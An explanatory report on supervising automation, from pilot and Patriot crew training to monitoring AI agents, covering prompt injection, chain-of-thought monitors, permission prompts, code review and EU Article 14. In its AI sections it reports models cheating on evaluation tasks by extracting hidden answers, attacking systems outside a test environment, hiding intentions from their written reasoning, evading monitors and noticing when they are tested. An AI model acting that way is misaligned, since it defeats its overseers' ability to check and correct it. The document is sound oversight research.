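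### Two trials of monitoring training

NASA researchers have since tested courses based on the idea that monitoring is sensemaking. *The Effects of Training and Flight Director Use on Pilot Monitoring Performance* describes an experiment in which 19 first officers from a major US airline each flew two descents in a Boeing 737 simulator, took an hour of training, and flew two more. The captain, who was secretly working with the researchers, left most of the problem-solving to the first officer and made scripted mistakes, such as selecting the wrong mode or calling for flaps when the aircraft was too fast.

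The four flights contained 15 such challenges, some from air traffic control or the instruments. The researchers scored how well the first officer identified and resolved each one, from 1 (clearly unacceptable) to 4 (ideal). In the training hour, the pilots learned to pose a question, gather evidence and decide what to do. They then watched a video of another pilot flying part of the same route and said how that pilot could have monitored better.

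The average score rose from 2.80 before training to 3.23 afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Thirteen pilots improved, five got worse and one stayed the same. They did not resolve the challenges significantly faster. About half the pilots flew scenarios 1 and 2 before the training, and the rest flew them after it, which allows a closer look:

| | Score of pilots who flew them before training | Score of pilots who flew them after training |
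|---|---|---|
| Scenarios 1 and 2 | 2.51 | 3.28 |
| Scenarios 3 and 4 | 3.17 | 3.19 |

Nearly all the difference is in the first row. The training may have helped mainly with scenarios 1 and 2, which tended to be harder. But each row compares different pilots, and the group that flew those scenarios second may have been stronger. That would exaggerate the training's benefit in the first row and hide it in the second.

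No control group flew all four scenarios without training, so practice in the simulator might explain the improvement. The pilots also returned to the same captain, and seeing him make mistakes for an hour could have led them to watch him more closely even without training. Because the second session came right after the training, the study can't show whether the benefit lasts.

In 2025, Billman and colleagues reported on a course that airlines could deliver much more cheaply, a web tutorial about anticipating problems during descent. Thirty-eight US airline pilots took it on their own computers, answering multiple-choice questions beforehand and again after a gap of two days. Their average score rose from 53.9% to 80.0% (from about 8 to 12 correct answers out of 15), and all but one improved. The test had two versions, which some pilots took in one order and the others in reverse, so an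 easier second test would not explain the gain.

This trial had no control group either, and pilots may have learned something from the first test. The gain was largest, at 33.7 percentage points, on concepts that the tutorial introduced and pilots were unlikely to have met before. It was 21.2 points on managing the aircraft's speed and height, where pilots already knew some of the techniques. The test shows that pilots could remember the ideas for two days and apply them to short written examples, but not that they would notice a wrong mode while flying. Billman and colleagues call transfer to a simulator the most critical question still open.

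### Training Patriot crews

After Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, the US Army's board of inquiry criticised their training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. Drills suit jobs with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up the equipment. In an air battle, the right next step depends on what is happening, and more than one sequence can lead to a good result. Hawley and colleagues warn that a trainee could meet the standard for every task and still not understand the battle.

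Supervising Patriot required crews to judge each engagement themselves instead of accepting the system's recommendation. To do so, they had to recognise when a classification might be wrong and know what evidence would settle it. Drills in which the system is always right give them no practice at either.

Crews also had little time to learn. According to estimates that Hawley and colleagues collected, an officer could qualify to control engagements about eight months after starting Patriot training. Enlisted operators took about nine months, and more than half of their 19-week course covered maintenance. Qualifying for the Israeli equivalent of the officer's post took at least 31 months, and US air traffic controllers who handle aircraft between airports took 28 to 40. These periods include time working in a unit or control centre as well as instruction, and the comparison doesn't show that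 longer preparation would have prevented the shootdowns.

Hawley and colleagues also cite an estimate that a complex skill takes at least 5,000 hours of deliberate practice with an expert coach, which is about two years and five months at 40 hours a week. Much of the unit training they observed was closer to free play, with little supervision or feedback.

Hawley and colleagues proposed a scenario-based course for Army crews, with instructors who had recently done the job and debriefings that explained why a decision was right or wrong. Crews would first master routine operations, then face confusing situations that included events they had not been briefed on. They would have to pass whole scenarios of known difficulty and would spend much longer as apprentices. Hawley and colleagues expected few crews to reach the highest standard unless the Army changed its training times and career paths.

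For *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (2019), Drzymala, Graves and colleagues interviewed 29 Patriot crew members, trainers and evaluators, and asked them to rank eight problems by how much harm each could do to a mission. In the average ranks below, 8 is the most harmful.

| Problem | Average rank score |
|---|---|
| Incomplete understanding of how the system works | 6.9 |
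| Failing to take in and combine critical information | 5.6 |
| Not understanding one's own role in the situation | 5.1 |
| Focusing on one thing and missing others | 4.8 |
| Not knowing what the system is doing or will do next | 4.3 |
| Trouble identifying aircraft and missiles when information conflicts | 3.8 |
| Accepting the system's recommendations uncritically | 3.0 |
| Managing the system's settings and firing decisions at once | 2.8 |

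The soldiers ranked a poor working model of the system first, and training for parallel checking should fill that gap. They ranked uncritical acceptance near the bottom, although the general who asked for the Army's first study had worried about crews' "absolute trust in automation". Specialist warrant officers, who tend to know the system well, ranked uncritical acceptance higher than others did. Drzymala and colleagues suggest that people may need to understand the system before they see this danger, but the groups were too small to test the idea. The rankings reflect opinions about what could go wrong and don't show how often each problem had occurred.

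Drzymala and colleagues proposed seven training measures to develop six skills: teamwork, decision-making, interpreting information, situational awareness, operating the system, and vigilance. The NASA review suggests that vigilance may be a poor target for training. Asked which one skill would help most, the soldiers most often named knowledge of the system, followed by critical or adaptive thinking. Several wanted to be better at remembering the large amount they had to read, or at finding things in the technical manuals.

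### Is training being asked to repair poor design?

That last request could equally be an argument for a simpler system. Employers can buy a course more easily than a new control room, so they may be tempted to train people to live with equipment that should have been fixed. For instance, an airline might teach pilots which altimeter the autothrottle uses instead of adding a label that shows it. Hawley and colleagues acknowledge that human limitations make it nearly impossible for people to compensate for unreliable automation as employers expect.

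One trial in the NASA review gives the objection some support. After the programme succeeded at the regional airline, researchers repeated it at a major airline and added a group that learned the briefing and monitoring steps but did not have them in its operating procedures. This group did worse than all the others, including crews who had only the usual training. Mumaw and colleagues describe training, procedures and displays as three influences on performance that work best when designed together.

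A display can show only what its designers or users have put into it. If a captain has entered 11,000 feet when the clearance was to 10,000, even a display that counts down to the level-off will count down to 11,000. To catch the error, the other pilot has to know from the clearance that the aircraft should level off at 10,000. Hawley and colleagues similarly argue that technology can amplify expertise but not replace it.

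This reply justifies teaching people to form expectations, but not to memorise facts that a display could show. Before paying for a course, an employer could give an expert the existing displays and a recorded fault. If the expert can't find the fault even with unlimited time, the displays lack the evidence and training won't supply it. If the expert finds it but takes longer than the time margin, supervisors need an earlier warning or an automatic response. Training is the most likely remedy when the expert finds the fault in time but the regular supervisors don't.

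## What changes when the automation is an AI model or agent?

Pilots can learn what every autopilot mode does because engineers defined the modes and wrote them down. No comparable list of behaviours exists for an AI agent, a program in which a language model's output determines the next step. The model generates text from the text it receives. Some of its output is a request to use a tool, such as a web search, a file editor or a payment system, and the tool's result is added to the model's input. An agent may repeat this cycle hundreds of times without human help. Its behaviour comes from training, so even its developers can't predict every step, and the same request may lead to different steps on different days.

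A supervisor can still check each link from inputs to outcome, but some links are much harder to read than others.

### The chain for an AI agent

Suppose an online shop asks a coding agent to fix a fault that applies a discount code twice.

| Link | In the example | What a supervisor can read |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, including the goal | The request, the shop's standing instructions, its existing code, and any web pages the agent retrieves | Everything in principle, but often too much to read in full |
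| Process | The model's calculations, with some reasoning written out in words | The written reasoning, if the developer provides it, but not the calculations behind it |
| Command | Tool calls, such as requests to edit a file or run a test | The exact text of each call |
| Actuation | The file changes, the test runs, or another system refuses the request | The tool's reply and the other system's own records |
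| Outcome | Customers get the discount once | The finished code, the test results and later sales |

The inputs need more care than a setpoint does, because an agent receives both its instructions and its data as text. If the agent retrieves a web page on which a stranger has planted an instruction, it may follow that instruction instead of the shop's. Security researchers call this prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's newest flagship model, resisted 99.79% of such attacks in the company's own automated tests, up from 96.23% previously. About one attack in 480 still succeeded, compared with one in 27 before. Attackers outside the company may use methods that the tests did not include.

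The wording of the goal also matters. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in a simulated environment. The model attacked systems outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A supervisor who read the instructions beforehand could have noticed the omission without understanding anything about the model.

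Commands are the easiest link to read, although a single tool call can run a script of several hundred lines. Actuation needs a separate check, as it did at Three Mile Island. A "sent" response from an email tool may mean only that a mail server accepted the message, so the supervisor needs evidence from the customer's end that it arrived.

People can read only part of a language model's process. The model calculates with billions of numbers that nobody can read as a line of argument, and the reasoning it writes may omit part of what led to an action. Developers don't always share even the written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, could examine Astra's written reasoning but not that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

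### When the agent can reach the scoreboard

So much of an agent's process is hidden that there is good reason to judge it by its results. This requires an independent measure of those results, and the agent may be able to interfere with that measure. Unlike an autopilot, which cannot tamper with the altimeter, a coding agent that has access to the tests for its work may be able to pass them without doing the work.

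METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, encountered this problem in June when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

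METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for instance, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same standard software for running agents. The estimate then depended on how it scored those attempts:

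| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves three properly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% (three out of six) if the tester discards the cheating attempts. The model's estimated time horizon is therefore below, above or exactly 20 hours, depending on how the tester treats cheating.

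METR does not consider any of its three figures robust. Based on other test scores and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not far beyond its best competitors, so the highest figure probably reflects the scoring more than the model's ability. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before METR could publish it, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

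Someone who saw only that the tests passed could not have told honest solutions from the others. To tell them apart, METR had to look at how the model reached its answers.

### Process and outcome supervision in training

Developers also choose between checking outcomes and checking process when they train a model. In machine learning, "supervision" often means the feedback that adjusts a model during training. Outcome supervision gives feedback on the final answer, and process supervision gives feedback on each step. This feedback is separate from human monitoring of the finished model, so a company could train a model on outcomes and still monitor its process when it is in use.

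The best-known comparison of process and outcome supervision is *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). It compares two ways of training reward models, which score solutions written by another model, rather than two ways of training a model to solve problems. For process supervision, people labelled about 800,000 steps in solutions to competition mathematics problems as correct, incorrect or neutral. For outcome supervision, a program checked the final answers.

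A process-trained reward model scores a solution by estimating the chance that each step is correct and multiplying the estimates. A ten-step solution scores about 0.82 if every estimate is 98%, but about 0.17 if one of them is only 20%. The researchers generated up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems and used a reward model to select the best. The process-trained model selected a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems and did better than the outcome-trained model at every number of solutions tested. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome-trained model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

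The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so that comparison was uneven. Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models trained on identical data, using their best reward model in place of human labellers, and process supervision still performed better. One reason they found is that checking only the final answer rewards solutions that are right by luck. Outcome supervision worked better when the large reward model also rejected correct answers reached through faulty reasoning.

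The result does not show that process supervision always produces a better problem-solver. Uesato and colleagues found in 2022 that the two methods led to similar final performance on school mathematics, although process supervision reduced the number of correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Lightman and colleagues used harder problems, a more capable model and far more human feedback, but left training the problem-solving model itself for later work.

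Many developers who trained models to reason at length relied on outcomes. In 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained its R1 model to reason largely by checking whether its final answers were correct. It reported that reasoning steps were hard to define outside narrow tasks, that individual steps were hard to judge, and that models learned to exploit a reward model that scored the steps.

Penalising a model in training for signs of misconduct in its written reasoning can also make that reasoning less useful to a supervisor later. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) penalised a model during training when its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model still cheated, but its reasoning no longer revealed the intention. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training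 GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning.

This differs from the work of Lightman and colleagues, whose labellers judged whether a step of mathematics was correct, not whether it looked suspicious. But any developer who wants to monitor a model through its written reasoning has to consider what training has already rewarded the model for writing.

### Is written reasoning good evidence of the process?

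An agent's written reasoning, often called its chain of thought, is the closest thing a supervisor has to a mode display. It may mention a plan to bypass a test before the agent has edited any files. But engineers wire a mode display to the mode it reports, while only training connects a model's written reasoning to its behaviour, and that connection can weaken. In 2025, a group that included several OpenAI researchers called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to watch agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*.

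People can't read everything that millions of agents write, so developers use a second model as a monitor. OpenAI compares monitors that receive different parts of the record:

| What the monitor receives | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and written reasoning only | Plans and motives that the model writes down | Anything the model does without writing about it |
| Inputs, actions and outputs only | Plainly destructive actions, such as deleting data without permission | Whether a poor result was deliberate or an honest failure |
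| All of these | More than either alone in most cases | Subtle misconduct that neither the reasoning nor the actions reveal |

To measure how much the reasoning reveals, testers need cases where they already know what the monitor should find. In one type of test, they add a hint to a question, check whether it changes the model's answers, and ask the monitor whether the hint influenced the model. In another, they set a problem that the model can solve only by using certain theorems, and ask the monitor which steps the model took. The score counts both the real cases the monitor catches and the innocent ones it clears, so a monitor can't do well by flagging everything.

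In these tests, monitors that could read the model's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions, and longer reasoning generally helped. But when OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra has more control over what its reasoning contains and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers instructed the model to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

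The overview says the findings come largely from tests of this kind, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. The most worrying results do, but OpenAI also found a decline in tests where nobody had asked the model to hide anything. The main cause was Astra's shorter, less informative reasoning. For reasoning of equal length, most of the gap disappeared, but it remained in two sets of tests. In those tests, the testers' change to the task had shifted the model's answers, but the model justified them in its reasoning on grounds that seemed unrelated to the change. A supervisor who read only that justification would have found nothing wrong.

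Astra's actions, by contrast, were easier to interpret than its predecessor's. This was partly a real improvement, since in some tests its final answers more often cited what had influenced them. In another test, however, the score rose only because Astra hid a violation less skilfully. Monitors that received the whole record still generally did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released the model anyway, because its tests indicated that Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect security and safety restrictions. In effect, OpenAI accepted weaker evidence about the process because the behaviour looked better. That argument is weaker if the model behaves differently in tests than it does elsewhere. Apollo found that in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra wrote that it might be in a test. Partly for that reason, Apollo does not regard the low rates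 of misconduct it found as substantial evidence either way.

METR had raised a related difficulty about GPT-5.6 Sol. METR found the model's overt misconduct reassuring in one respect, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR could become more concerned, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. A clean monitoring record is ambiguous unless supervisors know how well the monitor works. They can test it by planting known faults, as an instructor does in a simulator.

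The link between reasoning and behaviour may also change with a model's design. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes safety experts' alarm about looped transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more calculation without writing it down. Their main worry was that competitors would take the technique further until nobody could read the reasoning steps. OpenAI is quite confident that its design did not cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but is still investigating what did. It says that if similar declines continue, it would soon have significantly less confidence in its current monitoring.

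If an agent's written reasoning includes a plan to break a rule, that is a good reason to stop the agent and investigate. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### Approving, interrupting or reviewing

Most people who supervise agents have no monitoring team. They can approve each action before it happens, watch and interrupt, or review the finished work.

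| | Approve each action | Watch and interrupt | Review the finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person checks | A command that has not yet run | Reasoning, commands and effects as they appear | The result, and perhaps a log of how the agent produced it |
| When the person can prevent harm | Before anything changes | Until an effect becomes permanent | Before anyone uses the work |
| What this can miss | Harm that builds up from harmless-looking steps | Actions too fast to stop, or anything that happens while the person looks away | Side effects that leave no trace in the result |
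| What it costs | A decision for every request | Long periods of attention | Blocks of time for reading |

Approval can produce too many requests for a person to review carefully, though it looks safest because no command runs without that person's consent. If an agent asks for permission 200 times in a day, spending 30 seconds on each request takes an hour and 40 minutes. Spending three seconds on each takes ten minutes, but that is too little time per request to read a long script.

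People treat these requests more lightly than larger decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a 2026 post about the company's coding agent, users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of individual permission requests. The low rejection rate does not prove carelessness, because most requests may be harmless, and people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach. But people can also compare a plan with what they wanted, which may be harder to do with a single command.

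Many users have stopped approving actions one by one. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything.

In August, Anthropic made an automated checker the default for many of its customers. In the company's testing, people caught a disguised dangerous command 13.6% of the time, and the checker caught it 89% of the time. Anthropic sells the product, however, and *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent evaluation, found that the checker missed considerably more in deliberately ambiguous cases than the company had reported. People's low catch rate is still a serious problem for anyone who counts a click on "approve" as a check.

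The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users interrupted the agent in about 5% of work steps and experienced users in about 9%, although experienced users also let it run without approval more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking each step beforehand, which leaves little reason to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may reflect settings, since the agent asked for approval by default at the time and users learn to switch that off.

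The study counts interruptions but not the times people should have interrupted and didn't. The timing condition applies here too. Someone who glances at the screen every minute can stop an agent that is slowly rewriting the wrong file, but not one that deletes a customer database in two seconds. The Decoder also reports that some form of human oversight covered 87% of tool calls in simple tasks on Anthropic's public API, compared with 67% in complex ones. Complex tasks are harder to follow, though not always riskier.

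Reviewing the finished work avoids the constant interruptions, but it needs enough reviewers. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double output with AI. The paper examines 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues can review before they join the main version) from January 2024 to April 2026. By April 2026, AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

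| | Early 2025 | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pull requests | Baseline | 3.1 times the baseline |
| Number of reviewers | Baseline | 1.5 times the baseline |
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages understate how much code now goes without human review. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99. The number with a written comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers were doing more work but falling further behind. In both periods, about half of all pull requests received human approval without any comment, which doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code carefully or at all.

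The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses other defects, outages and code that will be hard to maintain. The study covers one company that was unusually keen on AI, so other companies may see smaller changes. Its automated reviewers add a check, but they can have the same weaknesses as the model that wrote the code, just as two processors can share a faulty specification.

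Even a careful reviewer sees only what is in the pull request. If the agent that fixed the discount code had copied customer records to an outside website while looking for the fault, its code could still be perfect. The shop would need to block that action or look for it in a log of the agent's tool calls.

### Monitoring as signal detection

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general framework for human oversight of AI systems, drawing on psychology, computer science and law. Its definition of oversight covers both a system's operation and its output, so it includes parallel checking as well as outcome checking.

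They describe monitoring as signal detection, the task of picking out meaningful signs from ordinary variation. A supervisor gathers cues and must decide how much evidence is enough to intervene. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which ten are harmful. A cautious monitor catches eight of the ten but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, or about 50 false alarms, so only about one alert in seven is real. Requiring stronger evidence might cut the false alarms to ten, but the monitor might then catch only five harmful actions. The better threshold depends on how much harm a missed action does and how much time a false alarm wastes.

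Gaube and colleagues set three preconditions for monitoring and two for intervention:

- **Information availability:** the relevant cues exist and reach the supervisor in time.
- **Information detection:** the supervisor can notice them among everything else.
- **Information interpretation:** the supervisor understands what they imply.
- **Oversight capability:** the supervisor has the authority, skill and willingness to act.
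- **Intervention feasibility:** an action is available that would reduce the risk in time and at an acceptable cost.

These preconditions help explain why oversight fails. If a developer withholds an agent's reasoning, the cue is unavailable. If the reasoning appears on line 4,000 of a log, the cue is available but hard to detect. A supervisor may also find the line but not realise that it describes a way round a test. Each failure needs a different remedy, and telling supervisors to be more vigilant addresses at most one of them.

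The framework also divides oversight among people who work at different speeds. In a hospital that uses AI to find bleeding in brain scans, a radiologist can correct one patient's report in real time. Developers can check thousands of scans for a gradual loss of accuracy that no single scan would reveal, and retrain the system. A compliance officer can enforce legal and contractual duties. This partly answers Bainbridge's objection that people can't check a machine that decides better than they do. Someone who can't judge each decision may still recognise a pattern in many of them.

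Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and applied it to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it revealed that two overseers might each leave the responsibility to the other. These exercises suggest that the template helps people find gaps in a plan, but the researchers did not measure whether it reduces harm. They also acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, which may need firm limits before deployment.

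### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that employers use to screen job applicants. A coding agent is not classed as high-risk merely because it acts on its own.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those that remain after other safeguards. The oversight measures have to match the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

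- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor its operation for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data such as their face, the Act also requires at least two competent people to confirm the identification separately before anyone acts on it. There are some exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

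These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but The National Law Review reported in July, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them. That law entered into force on 27 July. The duties will now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

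Article 14 covers both kinds of monitoring, since it mentions the system's operation as well as its output, but it does not specify how far into the process a supervisor must look. One employer might ask a recruiter to compare the software's shortlist with the job description. Another might also have someone check which data the software used, whether its scoring changed since the last update, and whether rejected applicants received the right letters. Both employers could claim to monitor the software's operation. Gaube and colleagues note that regulators will find it hard to turn the requirement into testable criteria.
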